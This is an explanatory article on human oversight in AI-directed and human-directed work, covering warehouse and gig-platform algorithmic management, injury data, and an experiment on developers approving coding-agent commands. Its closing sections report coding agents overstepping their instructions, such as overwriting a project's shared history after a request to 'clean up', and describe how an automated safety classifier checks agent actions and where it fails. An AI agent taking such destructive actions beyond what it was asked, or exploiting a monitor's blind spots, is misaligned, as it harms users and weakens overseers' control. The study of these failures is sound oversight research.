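# People directing AI and AI directing people at work: effects on human oversight, error catching and accountability

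## What does it mean for a person to direct an AI, or an AI to direct a person?

In some jobs, a person assigns tasks to an AI system and checks the results. In others, software assigns tasks to a person, sets the pace of work and scores the person's performance. Both arrangements are now common, and they put people in very different positions when the system makes a mistake.

Suppose a software developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault on a shop's payment page. A coding agent is a type of AI agent, a system that plans several steps and carries them out with tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. The agent searches the code, edits three files and runs the tests. When it tries to delete some old records, an approval prompt (a request for her permission) appears, and she refuses. She then reads the three edits, keeps two and has the agent redo the other.

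A warehouse picker logs in to a handheld scanner. The screen shows a shelf, an item and a quantity. He walks there, scans the item and drops it in a bin, and the next shelf appears. Software chooses the order and compares his speed with a target. He can press a key to report an empty shelf, but he has no key to report a problem with the whole list, such as being sent back repeatedly to an aisle he has just left. The minutes he spends looking for a supervisor to report it count against his rate.

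### Five questions

Five questions distinguish these two jobs better than the technology does: who sets the goal, who assigns the next task, who sets the pace, who judges the result, and who can stop the work. The developer's agent runs on a large AI model, while the scanner may run on fixed rules an engineer wrote years ago, yet the scanner has far more control over the person who uses it.

Work is *human-directed* when a person sets the goal, gives the AI its tasks and decides whether to accept the result. It is *AI-directed* when software does at least one of the following to a person: assigns their tasks, sets their pace or judges their performance. The table applies these definitions to typical versions of five jobs, though details vary by employer.

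| Job | Sets the goal | Assigns the next task | Sets the pace | Judges the result | Can stop the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer with a coding agent | Developer and employer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Radiologist with a tool that flags bleeding on head scans | Hospital | Hospital and radiologist | Hospital and radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist for one scan, hospital for the tool |
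| Warehouse picker with a scanner | Company | Software | Software | Software, then a supervisor | Supervisor or site manager |
| Courier on a delivery app | Platform company | Software | Mostly software | Software and customers | Courier for his own shift, platform for everything else |
| Call-centre worker with an AI writing assistant (mixed) | Company | Software routes the calls; the worker instructs the assistant | Software | Software scores the worker; the worker checks the assistant's drafts | Worker for a draft, manager for the call system |

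The goal column barely varies. A company sets the goal in both the warehouse and the software firm. The people who chose the picker's targets are still there, but they are further away and hard to reach from the warehouse floor. Most of the difference is in the columns for the next task and the pace.

A call-centre worker can direct one AI system and be directed by another within the same minute. She rejects a writing assistant's draft because it promises a refund the company doesn't give, while another program times the call and rates her tone of voice. We therefore have to ask who directs whom for each system she deals with, rather than for her job as a whole.

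The last column does not distinguish between stopping a system and stopping one's own work. The developer can halt the agent. The courier can log off, but the app keeps sending orders to other couriers, and any fault in it remains uncorrected. The platform can also stop the courier from working through deactivation, which means closing or suspending his account.

In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), the writer Cory Doctorow uses "centaur" for a person who is assisted by a machine, like a human head on a tireless body. His "reverse centaur" is a person who assists a machine and, he argues, often takes the blame for its mistakes.

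### Some terms

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software, with or without machine learning, to do tasks that human managers used to do. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), a paper for the OECD, defines it in nearly the same way and includes tasks that software only partly automates. The term is therefore broader than AI-directed work. If a program suggests a rota to a shop manager, who then changes half of it, that counts as algorithmic management, but a person still assigns the shifts.

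*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that this tendency increases as the machine gets better. If a system is nearly always right, a sensible person turns to other work, and if nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit that psychologists call "learned carelessness". People make the opposite error when they trust a system too little, or themselves too much, and *override* it even though it was right. To override a system is to decide to do something other than what it instructed or recommended.

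*Error catching* means noticing a system's mistake before it does harm. The usual measure is the share of mistakes that a person notices. If an AI system prepares 1,000 invoices and gets 20 wrong, a checker who spots 15 of the 20 has caught 75 per cent. But a checker who rejected all 1,000 would catch 100 per cent without distinguishing the wrong invoices from the correct ones, so it also matters how many of the 980 correct invoices a checker rejects.

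*Accountability* exists when an identifiable person or organisation must explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences. Sterz and colleagues suggest that more accountability may not always improve checking. An overseer who expects to justify her conduct may pay closer attention, but she may let a bad output through if she has to file a report each time she overrides the system and doubts that she can explain herself well.

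### What an overseer needs

*Human oversight* is a person's ability to understand what a system is doing, notice when it goes wrong, and stop or change it. Many workplaces assign someone this job, but that person may not be able to do it. Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to reduce it reliably.

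The first is causal power, which means the person must be able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem to the supplier. Overseers have no causal power if they can only watch, or if they have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a role in which the organisation ignores whatever they do.

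The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means sufficient knowledge of the situation. She must know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she could do about it and what would happen if she did. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough to reduce the risk. The developer who approves an edit without reading it has ample causal power but very little epistemic access. The picker has very little causal power but does have epistemic access, at least to the aisle in front of him.

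Self-control, the third condition, means the person can decide on an action and follow through. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.

Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, meaning that she must want to reduce the risk. She can fail this condition through malice or through a conflict between her roles. For example, a manager might have to keep a hiring program fair while inviting only the strongest candidates to interview. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people whom the program ranked lower, her two duties conflict.

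The first three conditions together are, on this account, what it takes to be morally responsible for something. Hence the slogan that effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It has an uncomfortable consequence for employers. If a person lacks the power or the knowledge to prevent a harm, then giving her the title of overseer doesn't make her morally responsible for it. (Legal responsibility may follow other rules, as Sterz and colleagues are careful to add.)

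Some experimental evidence supports the link between choice and responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and the drone's crash. These results concern how responsible people feel and don't show how many errors they would have caught.

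The four conditions are vague about, for example, how much knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues say this is deliberate, because overseeing a robot arm and overseeing an admissions program require different things, and because effectiveness comes in degrees. That is reasonable, but it makes the list more useful for identifying what an overseer lacks than for confirming that she has everything she needs.

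Time pressure can deprive an overseer of both knowledge and power, two of the items on the list. With only a few seconds to respond, she may not understand what she is looking at, and if the chance to override lasts only an instant, she may not reach the button in time either. In AI-directed work, the software that might be wrong often also sets the pace, so it determines how long the worker has to notice a mistake. Sterz and colleagues do not discuss AI-directed work of this kind, but the point seems to follow from what they say.

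### From the overseer to the organisation

The four conditions describe one person. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on these conditions and consider the organisation around that person. Their framework concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings.

They separate a *task layer*, where the AI system and its users do the work, from an *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. In a hospital, the task layer includes the scan-reading tool and the radiologist who uses it. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy. One person can work in both layers. For example, the radiologist using the tool may correct its report on a patient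 and also pass on a pattern of errors.

Oversight also divides into three kinds, according to what it acts on. Real-time oversight changes or halts a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight uses the accumulated record to retrain the model or redesign the task. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to insist that the supplier retrain a model. The picker's key for an empty shelf is a form of real-time oversight, while his complaint about the route needs systemic oversight, and a warehouse can easily have one without the other.

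Gaube and colleagues also break overseeing into steps that one can check. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires that she has the authority and skill to act, and that the action is feasible at that moment, given the effort, delay and cost involved. For the cases at hand, this improves on the account by Sterz and colleagues, who count an unattractive option as a real one. On their account, a picker who may leave the aisle to find a supervisor has some causal power, even if leaving lowers his rate. Gaube and colleagues take that penalty into account when they assess whether intervening is feasible.

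Sterz and colleagues consider an overseer effective if she meets the four conditions, whereas Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, she detects the system's errors and decides whether to override it. At the highest, she steps in when the system is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either alone.

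For AI-directed work, the most important word in their definition is "deliberate". They hold that an organisation must assign people to oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure. A developer who reviews an agent's edits has usually been assigned to do so, while a picker who happens to notice that the software is wrong usually has not. The picker may still catch the error, but on this definition he is a user in the task layer, and his observation has no effect unless somebody in the oversight layer is there to receive it.

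It is still unclear how well the framework works in practice. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template for documenting oversight and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. Finding that risk on paper is useful, but it doesn't show that workplaces with a completed template suffer fewer harms.

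### How common AI-directed work is

Surveys of algorithmic management produce figures from 14.5 per cent to 90 per cent, and the reason is mostly that they count different things.

The highest figures come from the OECD's survey of employers. Between June and August 2024, interviewers telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with 20 or more employees in six countries, according to a summary of the paper by Milanez and colleagues. They asked about 15 uses of software: four for instructing workers (such as allocating schedules or tasks), seven for monitoring them (such as tracking work speed, location or the tone of a call) and four for evaluating them (such as setting targets or punishing poor performance). A firm with any of these counted as an adopter. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports adoption rates of 90 per cent in the United States, 79 per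 cent on average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan.

A firm that merely records working time on a computer passes this test, and the OECD attributes the high totals to the breadth of its definition. The separate categories are more informative. In the four European countries, 69 per cent of firms had a tool that instructs workers and 67 per cent had one that monitors them, but only 35 per cent had one that evaluates them, compared with 11 per cent in Japan. In the United States, by contrast, more than three-quarters of managers reported that their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools. None of the 15 concerns who can stop the work, so the survey does not cover the fifth question. Among managers whose firms use such tools, the most common worry was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, which 28 per cent raised.

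EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports on the European Commission's Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026, which covered small and medium-sized companies and "mid-caps", the next size up. The survey found that 42 per cent use AI or algorithmic management and another 21 per cent plan to. The 42 per cent includes companies that use AI for any purpose, so it does not measure how many use AI to direct work. The most common use was customer service, at 47 per cent, while 36 per cent used it to monitor performance and productivity and 30 per cent for logistics, planning and staff scheduling.

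EUbusiness gives the 36 per cent as a share of all the companies interviewed, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives it as a share of those that use the tools. If these are current uses, the second reading must be right, because only 42 per cent of all the companies use AI at all, so 47 per cent of them cannot be using it for customer service. About 15 per cent of the companies surveyed therefore monitor performance with the tools, and about 13 per cent use them for logistics, planning or scheduling.

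In the same survey, 90 per cent of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automatic. These figures are employers' own accounts of their practice. They show that a person is formally in charge, but the four conditions require much more than that.

Counting firms doesn't show how many people work under software, since one large warehouse may employ more of them than a hundred small offices. A study by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), compares surveys of workers with surveys of employers. In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, algorithmic management affected 42.3 per cent of EU workers, ranging from 27 per cent in Greece to 70 per cent in Denmark. The similarity to the Eurobarometer's 42 per cent of companies is a coincidence. An earlier Eurobarometer put the share of workers at 51.3 per cent, while a 2024 survey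 of enterprises about workplace risks found algorithmic management in only 14.5 per cent of firms.

Of these, the Working Conditions Survey comes closest to measuring AI-directed work as defined here. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses it to measure whether computer programs monitor employees' performance, allocate their tasks and schedule their work. Narrower questions produced lower figures in a survey of more than 70,000 workers across all 27 member states. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports that 37 per cent of them said their employers use AI and other tools to monitor working hours, and 24 per cent had their schedules set automatically. These surveys suggest that software directs some part of the job for roughly a quarter to a half of EU workers. They don't measure for how many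 of them software directs most of the job, as it does for the picker.

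## How does software run a shift in a warehouse or on a gig platform?

A warehouse shift starts with customers' orders. In a statement answering a French regulator, Amazon says its system finds the nearest warehouse that holds the item, then works backwards from the promised delivery time to calculate when the parcel must leave. The system sorts all the orders into a queue by priority, and software assigns each picker part of it.

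Managers still decide how many people do each job, but they don't choose a picker's next shelf. When orders peak, Amazon moves trained workers between storing, picking and packing. Amazon says this also benefits workers by keeping each team's load manageable.

Most of the detail about what happens next comes from workers. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) report two years of research on people who work in Amazon's US warehouses. Cheon followed three worker-run online communities, two on Reddit and one on Discord, for a few hours a week at first and later for at least twenty. She also interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states, for 81 minutes on average. None was a manager, and she had no access to the warehouse floor. She recruited on forums where people swap complaints and advice, so her interviewees may be more critical or better informed than the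 average worker. The study is good evidence of how the system works from the workers' perspective, but weak evidence of how common each experience is.

### The rate and the clock

The picker logs in by scanning his badge, and the software then records the time of every scan. It uses those times to calculate his *rate*, the number of items he handles in an hour, which a screen may show him all day. It also measures the gap between one scan and the next, which workers call "scan to scan". It counts a long enough gap as "time off task", or idle time.

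Cheon and Erickson learned from the forums that a new picker must pick just over 200 items an hour, and 420 in peak season. For *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee heard of similar figures in warehouses where robots bring the shelves to the worker: up to 350 items stored, 450 picked or 600 small packages sealed in an hour.

Amazon says it has no fixed quotas. The committee's staff call this a word game and point to a 2020 letter in which the company denied using quotas and then described its "target performance expectations". The targets vary with the building, the season and the number of workers available, so whether Amazon's claim is true may depend on what "fixed" means. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that reaching 99.6 per cent of the rate counted as underperforming at his site, unless the manager thought he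 had an excuse.

A company can derive a target from past performance. In an invented example, a warehouse sets its target at the speed that three-quarters of its pickers reached last month, 100 items an hour, so a quarter of them necessarily fell short. If those people speed up or lose their jobs, three-quarters of next month's pickers may reach 104, and the same rule then raises the target without anyone deciding that the work should go faster. Someone in the company chose the rule and could change it, but the picker's supervisor probably can't.

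Supervisors in Amazon's French warehouses could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items in the last hour, the time worked and any interruptions, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), a summary of a decision by France's data protection authority, says the company also used such data to assess employees each week. One indicator flagged gaps of ten minutes or more, and another gaps of one to ten minutes.

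The American workers said managers intervened sooner. After three to five minutes without a scan, a manager could come over to ask why, give a verbal warning for a poor answer, and then escalate it. One interviewee said that more than two hours of recorded time off task meant instant dismissal.

### A blocked aisle

The numbers in this example are invented. A picker has a target of 100 items an hour and usually manages 105. At 10:20 his scanner sends him to a shelf in aisle 14, but a collapsed pallet blocks the way. The scanner has no key for reporting a blocked aisle, and reporting the shelf as empty would put a false entry in the stock records, so he goes to find a supervisor. He scans his next item 12 minutes after the previous one.

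In the other 48 minutes of that hour he works at his usual pace and picks 84 items. The software records a rate of 84, which is 16 below target, and one idle period of 12 minutes, but nothing about the pallet. He normally beats the target by five items an hour, so if nobody corrects the record, he will need more than three hours at his usual pace to make up the 16.

His manager can see the gap and ask about it. If she believes him and removes the 12 minutes, his rate becomes 84 items in 0.8 hours, or 105 an hour. Her judgement can therefore decide whether he gets a warning for that hour or is seen to have worked well. But her correction changes only his record. Unless somebody enters the blockage into the route-planning system, the software will send the next picker to aisle 14 as well.

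Cheon and Erickson's interviewees met real obstacles of this kind. When a conveyor line stopped, one worker's missed items still counted against her. Another's scanner logged him out while he was on his way to an item. The system recorded a third as on break for an hour when she had been working. Her managers believed her, and she felt lucky to be on good terms with them. Workers call explaining such gaps "bridging" dead time.

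### Managers who edit and workers who play

Cheon and Erickson call the manager in this arrangement a "context prober", someone who checks whether a bad number reflects a bad worker or an unusual situation. In these workers' experience, managers still made decisions, although some theorists had expected software to leave warehouse managers with none. Both software and managers watched the workers, who found only the managers unpredictable.

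A manager's edits may make the record more accurate or less so. Managers enter some work by hand, such as restocking stations or training new staff, because it produces no scans and would otherwise look like idleness. Workers also said that managers "hide hours" in the system to protect their own figures, since the company measures managers by the volume their teams handle per hour worked.

Workers alter the record as well, with what they call tricks. A picker who gets a route with long walks can log out for five minutes so that the software gives the route to someone else, then log back in for a better one. A worker storing ten copies of a book can scan one copy and the shelf ten times, then put all ten away in a pile. In "virtual picking", a worker prints the barcodes for the shelf and the item and scans them at a desk instead of walking to each shelf. Friends scan an item at each other's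 stations so that neither is recorded as idle.

Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks with an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory in the 1970s and noticed that he and his colleagues had turned beating their quotas into a game. The game made dull work bearable and got the employer more output. Most of the warehouse tricks seem to fit this idea. A worker who scans printed barcodes deceives the system, but she does it to meet the target, and so she accepts the target. Cheon and Erickson call this "active consenting-resistance". They distinguish it from quietly breaking a rule, such as by sitting on a crate of water where there are no chairs, and from refusing to play the game at all, such as by clocking in with a fake location. They found little collective action, and workers learned the tricks mostly online, because the pace and layout of the work left them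 few chances to talk to each other.

The tricks also weaken oversight, though this isn't a focus of the study. Scanning the shelf partly confirms that the worker is in the right place. A printed barcode lets the worker record the scan without that check, so a manager who sees an excellent rate may be looking at work that nobody verified.

### A shift on a delivery app

Couriers have no manager supervising them in person. Cameron and Rahman (2022) argue in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* that gig workers face deeper and broader control than other service workers, because the platform tracks them in real time, customers rate them, and both affect what work they get later. The details differ between platforms, so the numbers in the following example are again invented.

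At 18:40 a customer orders dinner. Software compares the nearby couriers, estimates how soon each could reach the restaurant and picks one. Platform staff have decided how much distance and past performance count in the match, but none of them looks at this order.

A courier's phone shows an offer of €5.40 for a 2.8-kilometre delivery, and he has 30 seconds to accept it. He has to weigh the pay against the hill on the route and the restaurant's reputation for slowness, possibly while cycling. If he lets the offer lapse, the software passes it to another courier and his acceptance rate drops.

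The courier accepts the order, and the kitchen finishes it 15 minutes late. The app records his location and the delivery time, but not the kitchen's delay. The food arrives cold, and the customer gives him one star.

The platform averages the courier's last 100 ratings and requires at least 4.60. Before this delivery he had 4.62, a total of 462 stars. The new one-star rating replaces an old five-star rating, so the total falls to 458 and the average to 4.58. The software warns him and offers him fewer orders. Good work doesn't help him straight away, since replacing an old five-star rating with a new one doesn't change the average. He has to wait for earlier bad ratings to drop out of the last 100. If he stays below 4.60, the platform may deactivate his account, and a human reviewer may first see the case when he appeals.

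In both the late kitchen and the blocked aisle, the software records an obstacle as a person's poor performance. The picker can at least explain himself to someone who knows the building. But having no human manager can give gig workers a sense of autonomy, even as it makes them more dependent on the platform, according to earlier research that Cheon and Erickson cite. A study of couriers for the delivery company Wolt described its system as "lenient". Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) explains that platforms also use similar systems to coordinate and control remote workers, such as online teachers and software developers.

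### Six mechanisms

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research from several disciplines and identifies six mechanisms by which employers use such software to manage workers. Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. The table gives typical cases of each mechanism and shows who could change the outcome.

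| Mechanism | Warehouse | Delivery app | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricting: limiting what a worker can see or do | The scanner shows one shelf at a time | The offer expires after some seconds | Designers of the software |
| Recommending: steering a worker's choice | The screen suggests an order for packing a box | A map suggests a busy district | The worker, who may ignore it |
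| Recording: collecting data on the work | Scan times and idle time | Location and delivery times | A floor manager in the warehouse; support staff on the app |
| Rating: turning data into a score | Items per hour against a target | Average stars | Whoever sets the formula or target |
| Replacing: removing a worker | Dismissal after repeated shortfalls | Deactivation | Managers or human resources staff; a reviewer on appeal |
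| Rewarding: favouring good scores | Praise or a preferred task | Bonuses or better offers | Managers in the warehouse; the platform's staff |

In these cases the person closest to the worker has power mainly over the recorded data about what happened, and little over the formula used to judge it. A floor manager can delete an idle period, but deleting idle periods one at a time won't fix a target that is too high for everyone. This may help explain why EPRS finds that most current systems assist human managers rather than replace their decisions, yet often intensify work despite that oversight.

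### Pace, strain and injury

Employers have substantial reasons to adopt these systems. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports productivity gains from automation of up to two- to four-fold. Eurofound's study of European workplaces also lists efficiency and risk management as reasons and, in finance and transport, sometimes regulatory compliance. Case studies described in Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* suggest that the technology can often reduce physical risks to workers but worsen psychosocial ones, such as stress.

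Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, used yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Warehouse robots were associated with a 40 per cent decrease in severe injuries, those that make someone miss work, and a 77 per cent increase in non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain. The robots take over the heavy lifting and long walks, while the remaining workers repeat a smaller range of movements at a faster pace. The rise in non-severe injuries was especially sharp in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale.

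The same researchers read thousands of workers' posts online. Workers in robotic warehouses said the job was less exhausting than in older warehouses, but they reported pick rates in some cases two to three times higher. Some burned out, and others said they would "zone out".

A cruder comparison gives a different result for serious injuries. OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, more than 54 percent higher than at its other sites. Robotic sites may differ from the rest in size, age and type of goods, and the two analyses may define "serious" injury differently. Burtch and colleagues' estimate is the better guide to what robots change, although it too is an association and covers a single company.

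Amazon and the Senate committee's staff disagree about whether the company's speed targets injure people. The staff calculated that Amazon had 6.54 recorded injuries per 100 workers in 2023, compared with 4.8 for all US warehouses and 5.4 for those with at least 1,000 employees. Amazon replied that its injury rate had fallen over five years while its deliveries became faster, and that the rate would have risen if speed caused injuries.

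The rate did fall, but nearly all of the drop came between 2019 and 2020. It was 9.01 in 2019, 6.59 in 2020, 7.64 in 2021, 6.97 in 2022 and 6.54 in 2023. Amazon's argument also has a gap, because the company says fast delivery doesn't come from pushing people to work faster. If so, we can learn little from delivery times about what happens to workers it does push.

During the pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers who missed speed requirements and gave them more time off. An internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, found that both changes lowered the risk of injury and recommended keeping them, but company leaders declined because of the possible effect on productivity, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024)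 reports that Amazon calls the analysis "debunked" and points to a Washington state judge's decision to throw out regulators' citations over certain injury risks. The low injury rate of 2020 fits Soteria's finding, but so many other things changed in warehouses that year that the rate is not conclusive evidence.

Another internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before risking a lower-back injury. At 450 picks an hour, counting one movement per pick, a picker would reach that number in about four hours and 20 minutes. Amazon says a pilot showed that the study team's proposed remedy was "ineffective" (Carrier Management, 2024), but that does not refute the estimate.

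Surveys cover many more workplaces in much less detail. Eurofound found that a computer program monitors the performance of 19 per cent of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18 per cent and sets the working hours of 10 per cent. These employees were more likely to say that technology sets their pace, and they reported more *job strain*, which Eurofound defines as demands that exceed a worker's resources, such as support or autonomy. Strain was linked most strongly to monitoring and automated scheduling, and least strongly to task allocation. In jobs that were already strained, monitoring was associated with even more exhaustion and conflict between work and family, while automated scheduling seemed, if anything, to help a little.

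That pattern suggests that being scored may wear people down more than being told what to do next. Other evidence doesn't quite fit this. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), using the European Commission's survey of EU workers, found that workers under algorithmic management had less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more stress. Algorithmic management was most strongly linked to lost discretion and more intense work where software regulated how people did their tasks and how fast. The two studies' findings may differ partly because they measure different outcomes.

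None of these surveys can show that the software caused the strain, because firms where work is already frantic may be more likely to buy the software. Eurofound's analysis also covers only employees, so it leaves out the many couriers who are self-employed. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) found the negative links almost exclusively in Central and Eastern Europe, with generally neutral results in the West. They attribute the contrast to labour market institutions. If they are right, much of the harm comes from what employers are free to do with the software.

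### Seconds left for checking

A target rate also fixes how long a worker can look at anything. At 200 picks an hour he has 18 seconds for each item, at 420 about 8.6 seconds, and at 450 only 8. Reaching, turning and scanning use up most of that. If the movements take *m* seconds and the target is *R* items an hour, the time left for checking each item is

3,600 / *R* − *m*

seconds. Suppose the movements take seven seconds, an invented figure. At 200 items an hour the worker has 11 seconds to notice that something is wrong, and at 420 he has 1.6. The target has roughly doubled, and the time for checking has fallen by 86 per cent.

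One indicator in Amazon's French warehouses flagged people for working too fast rather than too slowly. The "Stow Machine Gun" recorded an error when someone storing goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Amazon said it wanted employees to take enough time to inspect each parcel and move safely. CNIL fined the company €32 million, partly because it considered this tracking and the idle-time indicators excessive. Amazon then promised to drop the Stow Machine Gun and raise its idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes.

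France's highest administrative court disagreed with the regulator in December 2025 and ruled that the indicators were lawful. It found that keeping them all for 31 days was unlawful, however, and cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026). PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports the court's reasoning that the Stow Machine Gun helped to find storage errors and didn't dictate how fast anyone worked. Still, 1.25 seconds is a very low threshold. It might expose someone who scans the same book ten times in a row, but a worker could pass it while barely glancing at each parcel.

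These seconds are for checking the item in hand. Checking the software's instructions takes longer, because a picker has to remember earlier trips and compare notes with someone to tell that the route is at fault. Workers who "zone out" may also lack the self-control that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer, even when they have the seconds. A courier with half a minute to judge an offer is not in a much better position. The lost time can be calculated, but none of these studies counted how many mistakes workers noticed at different speeds, so the loss of error catching is only inferred from the lost time.

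## How many of an AI's mistakes do people catch when they are in charge?

Software development has the best data on how often people catch an AI system's mistakes when they direct it, because the computer records both a coding agent's written requests for permission and the developer's clicks in response. The warehouse studies could not count how often this happened. In one large experiment, people caught about one dangerous command in seven.

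An approval prompt usually shows a single command, such as one that deletes a folder. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these a day, often while thinking about something else.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

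Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through *auto mode*, a feature in which a second AI model decides whether to allow each of the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 per cent).

The testers did worse as their sessions went on. They rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. Either "learned carelessness" or tiredness could explain the testers' decline, and the published figures aren't enough to tell them apart.

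The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The first effect is probably larger, so developers at work may do somewhat better than 13.6 per cent. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected, so we can't tell how well they distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones.

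Anthropic also sells the product, so a finding that people add little by approving each step suits the company. It published these results while announcing that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans, and it says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. This commercial interest is a reason to want an independent replication, although the choice of testers alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 13.6 to 89.

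Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers rely on. Its experiment showed that people review poorly when they answer one prompt in a long stream of routine ones. It did not measure how many mistakes people catch when they sit down to examine a single change to a live database, which is a different task.

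### A thousand prompts

Suppose an agent sends a developer 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous. The figure of 10 is invented and probably too high for ordinary work. The table applies the experiment's rates to this example.

| Who checks | Share caught | Caught out of 10 | Let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
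| Testers early in a session | about 17% | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Auto mode | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |

A developer who answered all 1,000 prompts in one sitting would answer 950 of them after the fiftieth, so the first row describes her best.

Auto mode does far better, but it still misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands, or about one of the ten. If its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten gets through is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69 per cent, and a single command could do serious harm if it erases a customer database. The programmer Simon Willison pointed to this miss rate, though he accepts that auto mode is a better solution than constantly asking people to approve actions.

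In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. In the example, a developer who never made a mistake would approve 990 of the 1,000 prompts, or 99 per cent. A developer who rejected 3 per cent, as real users do, and caught dangerous commands at the testers' average rate would reject 30 prompts, of which only one or two would be dangerous. The rest would be harmless commands that she misjudged or didn't want. An approval rate alone can't distinguish her from a careful checker, which is why the experiment needed a planted command that everyone should have refused.

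Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In those sessions, nobody reviews individual commands before they run.

### How software checks an agent's actions

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing code inside the project folder, go ahead without the automated check. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, because a plausible excuse might lead it to approve an action it should block.

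It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, it wrongly stopped 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. The second stage reasons at greater length about whatever the first has stopped. This cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent, but it also let through more actions that should have been blocked. Together, the two stages missed 17 per cent, or about nine, of 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

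In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier identifies the overwriting as destructive but treats the request as permission for it. The user might be expected to catch this kind of error, since she knows what she meant.

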